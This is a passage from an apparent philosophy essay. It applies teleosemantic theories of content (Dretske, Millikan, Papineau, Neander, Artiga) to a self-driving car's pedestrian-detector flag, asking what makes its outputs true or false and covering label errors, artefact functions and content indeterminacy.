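A gap can also arise when the guide is correct but annotators make mistakes in applying it. Suppose the guide covers everyone, but annotators overlooked four out of five road workers crouching behind barriers. For images like these *q* is 0.2, so with *c* = 1 the best score is 0.2 and PED stays down. If the network began to detect the workers, its loss would go up. Random mistakes do much less harm. If annotators missed one pedestrian in twenty at random, the best score for a clear view of a pedestrian would be 0.95, and PED would still go up.

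Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for labelling mistakes in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, which crowd workers then checked. About 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average across the datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

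Those labels mostly name a whole image or text. In a detection dataset, annotators can also leave out a box, put it in the wrong place or draw one around nothing. Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, added such mistakes to well-labelled datasets and searched for them by checking where a trained detector's loss was unusually high. They then used the method to look for real mistakes. Up to 71.5% of the candidates it flagged in public test sets were genuine errors, and 97% in a company's private dataset.

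A method like this should work best on scattered mistakes, because the network will have learned any mistake that annotators made consistently. For the crouching workers, a score of 0.2 gives a loss of about 0.22 where the box is missing and 1.61 where an annotator correctly drew one. If the network has fitted its labels that closely, a search for high losses would flag the correct boxes and overlook the missing ones.

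In both studies, people had to decide which labels were wrong. Calling a label wrong requires a standard other than the labels themselves, such as the guide or the ordinary meaning of the class name. Someone who thinks the boxes alone determine what PED means therefore cannot say that any of the boxes are wrong.

The table shows how an output rates by each selector's standard when the selectors diverge. For the loss, "right" means that the output lowers the average loss.

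| Output | Loss | Labels | Release decision | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag up for a bin bag, because misses cost nine times as much | Right | Wrong | Right, if the team accepted such false alarms | Wrong |
| Flag down for a scooter rider | Right | Right | Right, unless the tests covered riders | Wrong |
| Flag up for a scooter rider, despite the guide | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the tests covered riders | Right |
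| Flag down for a crouching road worker | Right | Right by most boxes, wrong by the guide | Right, if the test boxes have the same gap | Wrong |
| Flag down for a faint figure at dusk, in a version chosen for its smooth ride | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

What the detector's output means depends mostly on the loss and the labels if training itself gives the detector its function, and mostly on the stated purpose if the engineers' intentions do.

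On the derived route, the network fairly clearly fails to perform its own function when it does not report the road worker. Engineers use this kind of training because it has produced networks that find what the engineers wanted found, and it has done so with mostly correct labels. Labels with a systematic gap therefore depart from the Normal conditions for training. A network trained on them is badly made but still has its function, like a can opener from a worn mould.

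The scooter case is harder because the annotators followed their instructions. If the designers approved the guide knowing what it left out, they had two incompatible intentions, and the training served only one of them. If a contractor chose the guide without telling the designers, the omission is more like the annotators' slip. Whether the flag is true then depends on who knew what, even though the weights and the images are the same in both cases. Accident investigators draw the same distinction when they ask whether an exclusion was a decision or an oversight.

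### Functions that people assign

Letting the designers decide could simplify all this, and Dretske's account of instruments makes that option attractive. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its states, how things stand with something else. Tachometers and doorbells both qualify, since a tachometer's function is to indicate how fast the engine is turning and a doorbell's is to indicate whether someone is pressing the button.

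If a fault makes a doorbell ring when nobody is at the door, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button. Feser (2010), discussing Dretske, explains that the bell gets this function from us and our purposes in using it. Scaruffi, in *The Nature of Consciousness*, reports that Dretske distinguished such devices from maps and codes, which have no causal link to what they stand for, and from natural systems, which have functions of their own. PED seems to belong with doorbells and gauges, because light from the pedestrian affects the score but people decided what the flag was for.

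On this view, the requirement is enough to justify the engineer's claim that the bus shelter report was false. The absence of a flag for the scooter rider was also false if the designers meant the flag to cover everyone.

The designer who makes that decision *assigns* a function, while the verifier who later relies on it *ascribes* one. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, illustrates the distinction with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Someone who decides to start using a cushion as a shoulder rest for the violin assigns it a function, whereas someone who tells a friend that the object in the violin case is a shoulder rest ascribes one. An ascription can be true or false, but an assignment can only succeed or fail. A verifier who writes that PED reports people on foot could therefore be mistaken, even if the designers could have made the claim true by deciding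 differently.

Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) uses a drinks machine to show that what a device's state means depends on what people decide to use the device for. One part of the machine enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and in those cases Q is a mistake. Then somebody ships the part to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as the US quarter, and installs it in a machine that should accept quarter-balboas. The part has not changed, but Q is now correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and a mistake when it is a US quarter.

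In Dennett's view, the part is a quarter detector, rather than a slug detector or a quarter-or-slug detector, only because of the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use it. The advertising counter that a car maker wires to the brakes is a similar case. On Millikan's theory, though, such a device can have two functions, one from each stage of its history. Dennett thinks instead that when more than one interpretation has good support, no deeper fact decides between them. If Dennett is right, there may be no answer to whether the lowered flag was false when the scooter crossed.

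That would trouble a philosopher who wants every state to have a definite content, but it should trouble a verifier less, because the team can write a clearer requirement and correct the guide. Their intentions will then support only one interpretation of the detector's later outputs.

### Borrowed meaning

These examples suggest that a machine's states get their meaning only from people. The philosopher John Searle used that idea to argue that computers cannot think. He held that our thoughts are about things in their own right, while a computer's states are about things only because of its programmer. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and they call the first kind *original* and the second *derived*.

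Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, describes Dennett's unusual reply, which accepts that computers have only derived intentionality but adds that the same is true of people. He argues that natural selection designed us much as programmers design computers, and that a shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper.

Nanay objects that this works only if selection helps to explain why people have the traits they have, which is controversial. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. On his view, a mouse has sharp teeth because of mutation and inheritance, not because its blunt-toothed relatives died. Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Either way, the objection has little force against detectors, because each training update calculates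 new weights as well as discarding bad ones.

Millikan's position is close to Dennett's in that she thinks intentions get their purposes from proper functions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that even if the brain mechanisms behind an intention have biological functions, those functions do not explain the more immediate way in which the person's intention is purposeful. If that is right, a detector made to fulfil an intention has a different kind of purpose from a heart.

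Dretske also claimed that people can respond to what a symbol means, while animals and machines respond only to the symbol. The planner is a good example of such a machine, since it would brake in the same way if someone renamed PED. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, rejects the contrast, arguing that a symbol cannot cause anything by having a meaning, even in people.

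A verifier can leave this dispute open. A fuel gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty is wrong, and it will strand a driver who believes it, wherever its meaning comes from. Likewise, if the PED flag gets its meaning from the engineers, it can still be false. But any vagueness in what the engineers meant would then make the flag's meaning vague too.

### Where intentions run out

The people on a large project rarely share a single intention. The safety team may want PED to cover everyone outside a vehicle, while the team responsible for the ride wants it to cover people who are about to step out. An executive may have promised investors something else. Koslicki, a philosopher who works on artefacts, thinks makers' intentions are much less powerful and discriminating than theories based on them assume.

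Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, suggests one way to limit who can give an artifact its function. If someone sitting at home decides that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest, the tower does not acquire that function, because the person has no control over it. Designers, producers and users do have control, which Artiga defines broadly to include moving an object or deliberately leaving it alone. The executive's promise would therefore count only if the executive could affect what the engineers built or shipped. The dispute between the safety team and the ride team would remain, because both have control.

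Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, makes the more basic objection that a maker's goals may help bring an object into existence, but only something like magic could put those goals in the object. Eaton prefers an account like Millikan's, based on a history of selection. The objection seems too strong, because a history of selection isn't in the object either. If past selection can give a can opener its function without physically changing it, it is hard to see why a past intention could not.

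Eaton's examples of changing function are more persuasive. Edison expected people to use the phonograph mainly for tasks such as dictation and recording the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music. The cigarette lighter socket in cars is now mostly a power outlet. Breeders first selected the Basset Hound's long ears to trap scent and now select them because people find them appealing, so the ears' function has changed even though their shape has not.

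Something similar could happen to PED. Suppose an engineer uses the flag to dim the headlights so they don't dazzle people on the pavement. On Eaton's account, that alone would not change its function, any more than scrubbing pans with a fork turns the fork into a scrubber. But suppose the manufacturer later fits a better detector for braking and keeps the old one in successive models because it works well for the headlights. Then its success with the headlights explains why new copies exist. Flagging a poster would still be a mistake, but whether PED flags a pedestrian hidden from the headlights behind a wall might no longer matter.

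Some devices have never done what people bought them to do. The ADE 651, a handgrip with a swivelling antenna, was sold by a British company to Iraq's security forces as a bomb detector. It had no working electronics, and in 2013 a London court jailed the company's owner for fraud. When the antenna swung towards a car at a checkpoint, did it falsely represent that there were explosives inside?

Theories of artefact function give very different answers:

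- If function comes from what earlier copies did, the ADE 651 did not have the function of detecting bombs. It sold because it looked convincing.
- If function comes from the maker's private intention, its function was presumably to bring in money from people it deceived.
- If users' intentions count, it was for finding bombs, because that is what the soldiers at the checkpoints used it for.

Beth Preston coined the term "phantom function" for a function that no item of its kind could ever perform. On her pluralist theory, an artefact can have one function because people reproduced earlier copies for it, and another because of what it now contributes to a larger system. The ADE 651 has never detected anything, so neither gives it the function of detecting bombs. Preston later proposed a criterion that allows phantom functions to be proper functions, but *The Problem of Phantom Functions*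 argues that this criterion cannot explain why a device is *supposed* to do anything.

For Artiga, an effect is a central case of an artefact function when people with control intend it and it also helps explain why people made more of the item. Either condition is enough for a marginal function, so the ADE 651 is a bomb detector in roughly the way an amulet is protection against the evil eye. Kroes describes two other positions. Peter McLaughlin holds that agents can give an object a function regardless of what it can do. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes hold that a function is relative to a plan for using the device and an account of how it behaves. Their theory concerns when someone would be justified in ascribing a function, so it can distinguish a seller who knows the account is false from a soldier who has reason to trust it.

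A pedestrian detector that works may still have a specification that includes something it cannot do. Imagine a specification that requires PED to cover people 500 metres away, for a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. By the rule 1.7*f*/*b*, someone at that distance is about seven pixels high, and suppose that no version of the detector has ever found anyone so small. If the designers' words determine what the flag means, a lowered flag is false whenever someone stands on the road 500 metres away. If past successes determine it, the flag's meaning does not cover that distance. It seems best to say that the specification requires something the detector has no means of doing. A verifier should report that as a fault in the specification, rather than count thousands of distant people as individual errors of the network.

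### Whether stipulation is enough

For many purposes, the team could write "PED means that there is a person ahead" in the specification and leave it there. Other engineers can learn from the specification how to use the flag, and testers can check the flag against it. If designers can assign a content to PED in this way, teleosemantics may seem unnecessary.

But a team could attach the same declaration to a flag that a random number generator switches on and off. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, whose credit score of 550 comes from a neural network. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is, and she asks what *makes* it mean that. The bank replies by describing the training, in which programmers compared the network's outputs with scores that human assessors had given past customers. Whether or not that history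 is enough to make the number a measure of creditworthiness, her question is reasonable, and repeating the bank's definition would not answer it.

Dretske's later work offers a way to describe what is missing by distinguishing *triggering* causes from *structuring* causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat bending a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The structuring cause is the reason someone connected the thermostat to the door, which might have been to cool the house, to let the dog out or as a joke. Saying that the bent strip means "the dog wants to go out" would not explain why the thermostat was connected.

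Engineers connected PED to the brakes because it went up when people were ahead. That reason involves the detector's behaviour as well as the engineers' wishes, and it isn't true of the flag that runs on random numbers. So the history helps determine PED's content even where the designers' intentions decide between one content and another.

One could also stop talking about content and treat PED only as evidence that someone is ahead. Cappelen and Dever consider this option for a stop sign detector, but are sceptical. They conjecture that a satisfactory account of why such evidence is reliable would come close to being a theory of content. They also point out that if a few strips of tape on a sign stop the system from responding, it has misclassified the sign only if it really was a stop sign detector. An engineer who no longer attributes content to the system can record that the correlation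 broke down, but has no grounds for saying that the system got the sign wrong.

Stipulation helps least with the network's thousands of internal features, because nobody wrote a specification for them and most have no name. Dretske's account of learning is more useful here than his account of instruments. His example, as Lockery and Stich describe it, resembles Garson and Papineau's rat. Through rewards, a brain state that indicates a light comes to cause lever-pressing because it indicates the light. In Dretske's view, this gives the state the function of indicating the light, even though no engineer assigned it that function.

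A feature inside the detector similarly gained its influence over PED by helping to predict where annotators had drawn boxes. Its function may therefore depend on the labels, even where the flag's function depends on what the designers intended. In the scooter case, suppose one feature lowers the score whenever a standing figure is holding handlebars. That feature did what training had selected it to do, but the flag was still false. Retraining on the same labels would probably produce a similar feature, so the repair has to start with the annotation guide.

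## Whether content is fixed by what causes an output or by how it is used

The detector raises the PED flag and the planner acts on it, so the detector is the flag's *producer* and the planner is its *consumer*. Teleosemantic theorists disagree about whether the producer's or the consumer's function gives the flag its content. Dretske and Neander hold that a state represents what its producer has the function of indicating or responding to. Millikan and Papineau put more weight on the consumer, and hold that a state represents whatever must be the case for the consumer's response to work. PED is true on both approaches when a person is standing in the road. The approaches can give different results when the planner treats a deer like a person, or when no planner reads the flag.

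### How learning recruits an indicator

Dretske starts with indication that involves no function, as when smoke indicates fire. On his strictest definition, R indicates F only if P(F | R) = 1 given certain background conditions. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, so R can be in error only if it has the *function* of indicating F.

A state can get its function from learning, as in Dretske's rat. The rat had a state that indicated the light before training, but that state had no effect on lever-pressing until rewards linked the two. If something else later triggers the state in the dark, the state misrepresents. Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief* that a thermostat's designer decides what its metal strip has the function of indicating. Engineers recruited PED for the brakes in much the same way.

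Use therefore matters to Dretske too, since an indicator acquires its function by taking control of something. But what it represents depends on what it indicated at the time, and it will have indicated many things. As Stich points out, the rat's state also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the lever will now produce food. Dretske relies on an intuitive notion of function to choose among these, and Stich's own intuitions don't determine which to choose.

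Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a related dilemma, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that PED went up 1,000 times in the tests that persuaded the engineers to use it, 970 times for people and 30 times for posters. Then P(person | PED) was 0.97, which is too low for PED to have indicated people on the strict definition. PED did indicate "a person or a poster of one", with probability 1, so it came to represent that, and the flag at the bus shelter was true. If we relax the definition so that 0.97 is enough, PED indicated both "a person" and "a person or a poster of one", and the definition doesn't determine which it came to represent. The strict definition therefore gives PED a definite content but leaves little room for error, while the loose one allows for error but leaves the content unsettled. The engineers' intentions could settle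 it, as the designer's do for the thermostat, but content would then depend less on correlations than Dretske wanted.

Neander replaces indication with causation. A perceptual system responds to something when that thing causes it to change state, and the resulting state represents the cause the system was selected to respond to. But a pedestrian causes PED by way of light that reaches the lens, so the detector responds to both, and the account must settle which one PED represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander solves this by asking which response was the means to the other. Engineers wanted a detector that responds to patterns of light so that it would respond to people, not the other way round. PED is therefore about people rather than light.

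Since the theory requires a causal response, it also limits what PED can represent to properties that can affect the detector's score. Being alive may not be one of them. For the same reason, Neander takes the frog's prey signal to represent something small, dark and moving rather than food.

### Papineau's schema and the braking distance

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the first, look up at the second and look down at the third. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, argues that the second call means "eagle" because looking up is the right thing to do when an eagle is near. It would still mean "eagle" if most of the calls came from monkeys that had seen a cloud or an aeroplane. He generalises the example with four letters:

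- R is the representation.
- B is the behaviour with which the consumer responds to R.
- E is the end that the consumer has the function of achieving.
- C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E.

R then represents C. Applied to the car, R is PED together with its distance, B is braking, and E is that the car stops short of whatever is in its way. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

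*v*²/2*a* = 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m

and it takes 2.5 seconds to stop. If the object is 14 metres away, as at the bus shelter, the car reaches it at about 7.5 m/s, and B fails to bring about E. The condition that makes braking succeed therefore includes a distance as well as a kind of object. If the object is 200 metres away, the car stops in time, but only in the sense that it would have done so with much later braking too. What makes braking *now* worthwhile is something in the path at a little over 18.75 metres.

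It would be odd if PED meant that, because its meaning would change whenever the car changed speed. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is only 8.3 metres. But the planner also uses the reported distance, which it compares with the stopping distance at the car's current speed. This comparison works at every speed only if the reported number matches the actual distance in metres. Millikan treats the honeybee's dance similarly, with a single rule that connects each possible dance to a place where there is nectar.

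The distance reading can therefore be false when the person flag is true. The rule that assumes everyone is 1.7 metres tall overestimates the distance to a child who is 1.2 metres tall. If the planner brakes when the reading falls to 18.75 metres, a child that height standing in the road is really 13.2 metres away, and the car hits her at about 8 m/s. The software has applied its rule perfectly, but the reading is more than five metres too high.

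Whether braking works depends on the road as well as on the distance to the object. On a wet road where the car manages only 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres to stop, so PED might seem to mean also that the road is dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same worry about Millikan's theory, on which a frog's signal might seem to represent oxygen and gravity, since the frog needs both. Some of her interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the signal count. The road is no drier when PED is up than when it is down, so on this view dryness is not part of what PED means, and a collision on a wet road does not show that the flag was false.

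A lorry close behind the car is a more awkward example, because sudden braking can then cause a crash. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal would have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". By the same reasoning, PED would mean "person ahead and no lorry behind". Millikan replies that a signal can have such specific content only if its producer is sensitive to the relevant information. A forward-facing camera receives no information about what is behind the car. This reply seems right, but it makes the flag's meaning depend partly on its producer, so on her theory use alone does not fix content.

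### When the planner brakes for anything

Suppose the planner brakes in the same way for people, deer and wheelie bins, and its purpose is to keep the car from hitting things. A deer steps into the road 20 metres ahead, PED goes up and the car stops in time. Braking succeeds for the same reason it does with people, because something solid is in the path. By Papineau's schema, PED means "obstacle", so the output is true. But the training label was "pedestrian", and a test based on that label would score the same output as a false alarm.

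Giving the detector more classes would not help. If it had separate flags for people, deer and bins, and the planner treated them identically, then on a use-based theory all three would mean "obstacle", so raising the deer flag for a bin would not be a misrepresentation. On a cause-based theory, the flags could still differ in content, because training selected each for responding to a different kind of thing.

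One could object that the planner's real end is to protect people, which stopping for a deer does not do. Papineau has an answer based on what he calls *specific functions*. The heart helps supply the body with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood, because a failure to deliver oxygen may be the fault of the lungs. Likewise, the planner helps protect people, but its specific function is to stop the car short. It has done its job even if a pedestrian then trips on the kerb and hurts herself. This does not quite settle what the planner has to stop short *of*. If engineers had kept the braking rule only because it spared pedestrians, and had been indifferent to deer, a use-based theorist could say that the planner's end was to stop short of people, so a deer would make the flag false. The objection depends on the planner's history, and it is weak if the designers were also glad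 to avoid deer.

With a more sophisticated planner, the use-based view can again include "pedestrian" in the content of PED, without appealing to what engineers cared about. Suppose the planner predicts where each person will go by assuming that people walk at about 1.5 m/s. Anyone more than 3.75 metres from the car's lane needs over 2.5 seconds to reach it, so a car that can stop in that time can wait before braking. A deer running at 10 m/s covers 3.75 metres in less than 0.4 seconds. This planner's responses therefore succeed only if the flagged object moves like a person, so a deer makes PED false on the use-based view too.

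This example also shows how a state can have use-based content without controlling the brakes directly. The part of the planner that makes predictions is the flag's immediate consumer, and it produces another representation. Papineau allows for this in vision, where a mechanism that detects edges passes its results to one that constructs whole objects. The first mechanism's outputs represent edges because the second treats them in ways appropriate to edges.

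### An output that no component reads

Now suppose a car maker replaces the separate detector and planner with an *end-to-end* system, a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking. The network keeps a branch, or *head*, that outputs PED, but only the dashboard software reads this flag, which it uses to display a small figure on the screen.

On the standard use-based theory, as Artiga formulates it in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, a state is a representation if and only if it stands between a sender and a receiver with suitable functions. Without a receiver, the flag is not a representation and so cannot be false. But the receiver need not be part of the same machine. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water to warn of danger, the receivers are other beavers. Likewise, the flag's receiver could be the driver who looks at the screen.

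The figure's meaning would then depend on how the driver is supposed to respond to it. If she should brake when she sees it, it means that someone is ahead. More plausibly, she uses the screen to check what the car has detected, and takes over if a pedestrian doesn't appear. In that case the figure means something like "the car is taking account of this person". In an end-to-end system, that can be false even when the person is there, because the head and the controls are separate outputs of the network. The head may detect a pedestrian who has no effect on the steering or braking.

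In a driverless taxi with no screen, the head might have no receiver. Neander could still give its output a content if training counts as selection, because her theory requires only that the producer have a function. In his 1984 paper, Dretske calls a representation "causally inert" if none of its information can be used to control behaviour. A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall, but a photograph of a white cow would do just as well. The first photograph still represents a horse, but that has nothing to do with how it covers the hole. By that standard, the unread head is causally inert. It may represent pedestrians if its designers gave it that function, but this doesn't explain anything about how the taxi drives.

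On all these views, a verifier who shows that the head is accurate has not shown that the car will brake. If some state of the network represents pedestrians for the purposes of driving, it is whatever internal state the controls depend on, and the head may not be a good guide to that state.

### One output with two readers

The opposite difficulty arises when several components read one output. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga lists this among the problems of extending use-based theories from animal signals to brains. The basic theory has one sender and one receiver, but a sender in the brain may have many receivers. Artiga turns to signalling models from evolutionary game theory for help.

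Two readers are enough to show the problem. Suppose again that the car uses PED to dim the headlights for people's sake, as well as to brake. The two responses succeed in different conditions:

| What raises PED | Does braking serve its end? | Does dimming serve its end? |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the road | Yes | Yes |
| A deer in the road | Yes | No |
| A person on the pavement | No | Yes |
| A bin on the pavement | No | No |

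A use-based theorist could look for a single condition under which both responses succeed. Only the first row qualifies, so PED would mean "a person in the road". That is very close to what the engineers had in mind, though neither consumer distinguishes exactly that condition. But PED would then be false when someone is on the pavement, even though the headlights dimmed correctly. Adding more consumers could narrow the content further.

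Alternatively, PED could have a different content for each component that uses it, "an obstacle in the road" for the planner and "a person ahead" for the headlights. A deer in the road would then make the flag true for the planner and false for the headlights. This view fits better when the two components work independently, because either could go wrong without the other. A single content makes more sense if one planner uses the flag for many decisions, such as braking, steering and sounding the horn.

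Neander's view doesn't require this choice. The detector has a single history of selection, so PED has the same content however many components read it, even if a software update adds another. Dretske's view may require it, since engineers could have recruited the flag for the brakes because it indicated one thing and for the headlights because it indicated another.

### The kimu

The best-known objection to use-based theories is an imaginary case by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu an internal state that responds to red things and a tendency to approach them. It climbs a hill each morning to see the red sunrise and so escapes the snorf. Its descendants inherit the trait and flourish, entirely because it keeps them away from snorf.

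On a use-based theory, the state means something like "no snorf here", because approaching red things benefits a kimu only when it leads away from snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd. A kimu alive today might never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. It is more natural to say that the kimu see red and like it, and Neander's theory also implies this.

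The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan, a use-based theorist, accepts the conclusion and distinguishes the property that causes a state from the property it represents. Without this distinction, a tortoise could not represent something as food, because it cannot see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price, another use-based theorist, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for the kimu to climb a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see red may be reason enough, and a psychologist who studies how the kimu's vision works may not need their behaviour to look reasonable.

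Papineau's reply is the most useful for thinking about machines. He suspects that the example seems absurd because we imagine the kimu with a general-purpose visual system, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. With such a system, the state would have to suit all those activities, and it might well represent red. But in Pietroski's original story, the state does nothing except keep the kimu away from snorf, so "no snorf here" is not such a strange reading of it.

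A robot could be in the same position as the kimu. Suppose a delivery robot learns by trial and error to turn away from brightly lit shop fronts, because turning away reduces collisions with the crowds that gather there. If an internal state responds to the light and only makes the robot turn away, then under Papineau's schema it means "crowd ahead". If the same state also adjusts the camera's exposure and helps the robot find a lit charging point, "bright light" is more plausible. An engineer can often find out what else in the robot depends on the state, whereas we have to imagine the rest of the kimu.

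Suppose the robot turns away from a bright window in an empty street at night. The state is false if it means "crowd ahead" and true if it means "bright light". The two engineers at the bus shelter could have disagreed in the same way even if they had agreed on the car's purpose.

### The training data or the planner

A verifier who accepts a cause-based theory should examine how the detector came to respond as it does, by looking at the training images and their labels, the tests engineers used to choose this version, and the properties that change its score. The planner matters mainly as evidence of why engineers recruited the flag. On a use-based theory, the verifier should read the planner first and work out what must be true of the road for each of its responses to PED to achieve its end. The training data show how reliably the detector raises the flag in those conditions, but they don't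 determine what the conditions are.

The two kinds of theory have different consequences when a manufacturer updates the planner but not the detector. Suppose the new planner steers round bins but still brakes for people and deer. On a cause-based theory, PED means what it meant before, so earlier test results for the detector still count. On a use-based theory, its content has narrowed, and a flag raised for a bin, which used to be true, is now false. The verifier therefore has to score the old results again.

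Teleosemantics ties function to history, so earlier planners may matter as well as the one now running in the car. A new planner has no past successes, so its ends come from what its designers intended, or from earlier planners whose successes led engineers to keep part of the design. To identify those ends, the verifier would need the change log as well as the code.

The use-based theory fits least well with detectors that engineers build without a particular planner in mind. In Millikan's examples, selection or learning has shaped producer and consumer to work together. But a supplier may train a detector on labelled images and sell it to several car makers. Before any of them installs it, only the supplier's test software consumes its outputs, and on the use-based theory their content can only come from the uses the supplier intends. On a cause-based theory, the outputs already have content,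 which the supplier could verify once for every customer. If content depends on use, each car maker has to work out what the outputs mean in its own car, and two could correctly reach different answers about the same detector.

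## Whether a detector represents pedestrians or only what usually goes with them

Even after deciding between the producer and the consumer, PED could still mean several things. A person in the road is also an upright shape, a solid object and the source of a certain pattern of light, and all of these were present whenever the detector and the planner did their jobs. A theory has the problem of content indeterminacy when it doesn't settle which of the contents that fit the same history is the right one. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog.

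### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. Such things are often flies, which the frog eats. A state of its brain links the sight to the snap, and Jerry Fodor asked why we should take that state to represent a fly rather than a small, dark, moving thing, since a healthy frog snaps at either. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, adds "frog food" as a third candidate. When a frog snaps at an air-gun pellet rolled past it, the state is false if it means "fly" or "frog food", and true if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

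All three candidates help to explain why frogs have this mechanism. Frogs struck small dark things to catch flies, and caught flies to eat. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's observation that theorists face a trade-off in choosing among the candidates. If the state means "small, dark, moving thing", it is nearly always true. If it means "food", it is false more often, but it is worth more to the frog when it is true.

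At least three kinds of indeterminacy affect PED:

- Properties that occurred together. The people the car braked for were upright, solid and mostly moving at walking pace.
- Links in one causal chain. A person reflects light, the light forms an image on the sensor, and the resulting pixels raise the score.
- Nested benefits. By braking, the car avoids hitting someone, which prevents an injury, which prevents a lawsuit, which helps the manufacturer stay in business.

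In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls the problem of properties that occur together "vertical" and the problem of the causal chain "horizontal", and thinks the two problems may need different solutions.

### Where the chain of benefits stops

Papineau's idea of specific functions, which limited the planner's job to stopping the car short, also applies to nested benefits. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. If the frog can't swallow or digest an insect, some other part has failed. Papineau concludes that the frog's state represents a flying insect.

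He once thought that the state's content was indeterminate, because the same signal also belongs to a larger system that swallows insects and a still larger one that digests them. He changed his mind after considering how we divide such systems into parts. We can divide the larger system into a part that catches and a part that swallows without mentioning the signal. We need to mention the signal only when we divide the catching part further, so it belongs to that part.

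By the same reasoning, PED does not mean "possible lawsuit ahead". The argument is easier to apply to a car than to a frog, because engineers themselves divided the car into components and designed PED to pass between two of them.

Bergman objects that the content can still become too specific, a complaint Neander made about Millikan's theory. The frog has no other system that checks for poison, so the prey-catching system's function might be to catch only insects that are not poisonous. Braking makes no difference if the pedestrian was about to step back onto the kerb, and nothing else in the car checks for that, so PED might mean "a person who is going to stay in the way". One could reply that the planner's function is only to stop short of where the person is, which it does whether or not the person steps back, but then we have chosen the description of the function that gives the content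 we wanted.

### The property that explains the others

Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target crosses its view in a certain direction. The dragonfly then chases the target and catches it about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. To deal with the causal chain, Artiga follows Millikan and looks at the consumer, here the system that steers the dragonfly. Once the neurons have fired, the chase can succeed only if there is a mosquito. The pattern of light on the eye matters only because it made the neurons fire, so it is not part of the content. Likewise, PED is not about light or pixels, because once the flag is set, whether braking helps depends on what is in the road.

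That still leaves properties that occur together, since the mosquito was also small, winged and nutritious, and the dragonfly needed it to be. Artiga's proposal has two further steps:

1. List the properties that one must mention to explain the consumer's past successes.
2. Find the property, or group of properties, on the list that best explains why the rest tend to occur together. That is the content.

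One can compare the properties by listing every pair ⟨F, G⟩ in which F helps to explain G and counting how often each property comes first. Being a mosquito helps to explain having wings, being small and being nutritious, while being small explains neither having wings nor being nutritious. Being a mosquito comes first most often, so the neurons represent a mosquito.

For a planner that relies on people moving at walking pace, the list might include being a person, being solid, being upright and moving at about 1.5 m/s. Being a person helps to explain the other three, and none of them explains much about the rest, so PED means "person". This seems right, and it doesn't depend on what the engineers wrote down. If the planner treats people, deer and bins alike, PED would mean "a person or a deer or a bin", or roughly "obstacle". Similarly, real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and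 Artiga accepts that their neurons represent "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", for which "bug" is a fair approximation.

The proposal works less well when the detector has only a training history. Properties in a dataset may occur together because of how someone collected the images, whereas in nature the reason usually has nothing to do with the observer. Suppose a team photographed most of its pedestrians with one camera and most of its empty roads with another, whose pictures are slightly bluer. A warm tint then predicts the label "pedestrian", although neither people nor the tint causes the other. If success just means matching the labels, both properties belong on the list and neither explains the other. Artiga lets the content include both in such cases, so PED would mean something like "a person in a warm-tinted picture". Once a planner uses the flag, the tint no longer belongs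 on the list, because it never helped a car to stop.

### Accepting more than one content

Bergman doubts that indeterminacy is a problem. Theorists disagree about how to give the frog's state a single content, and about which content is right. Some want the content to make sense of what the frog does, which favours "fly" or "food". Others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that no single answer is correct.

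The frog's history excludes most candidates for what the state represents, including pellets and distant helicopters. If the state could represent anything, that would be fatal to teleosemantics. Bergman compares the remaining uncertainty to the vagueness of "bald". It is unclear whether some heads count as bald, but a full head of hair clearly doesn't, and people use the word without much trouble.

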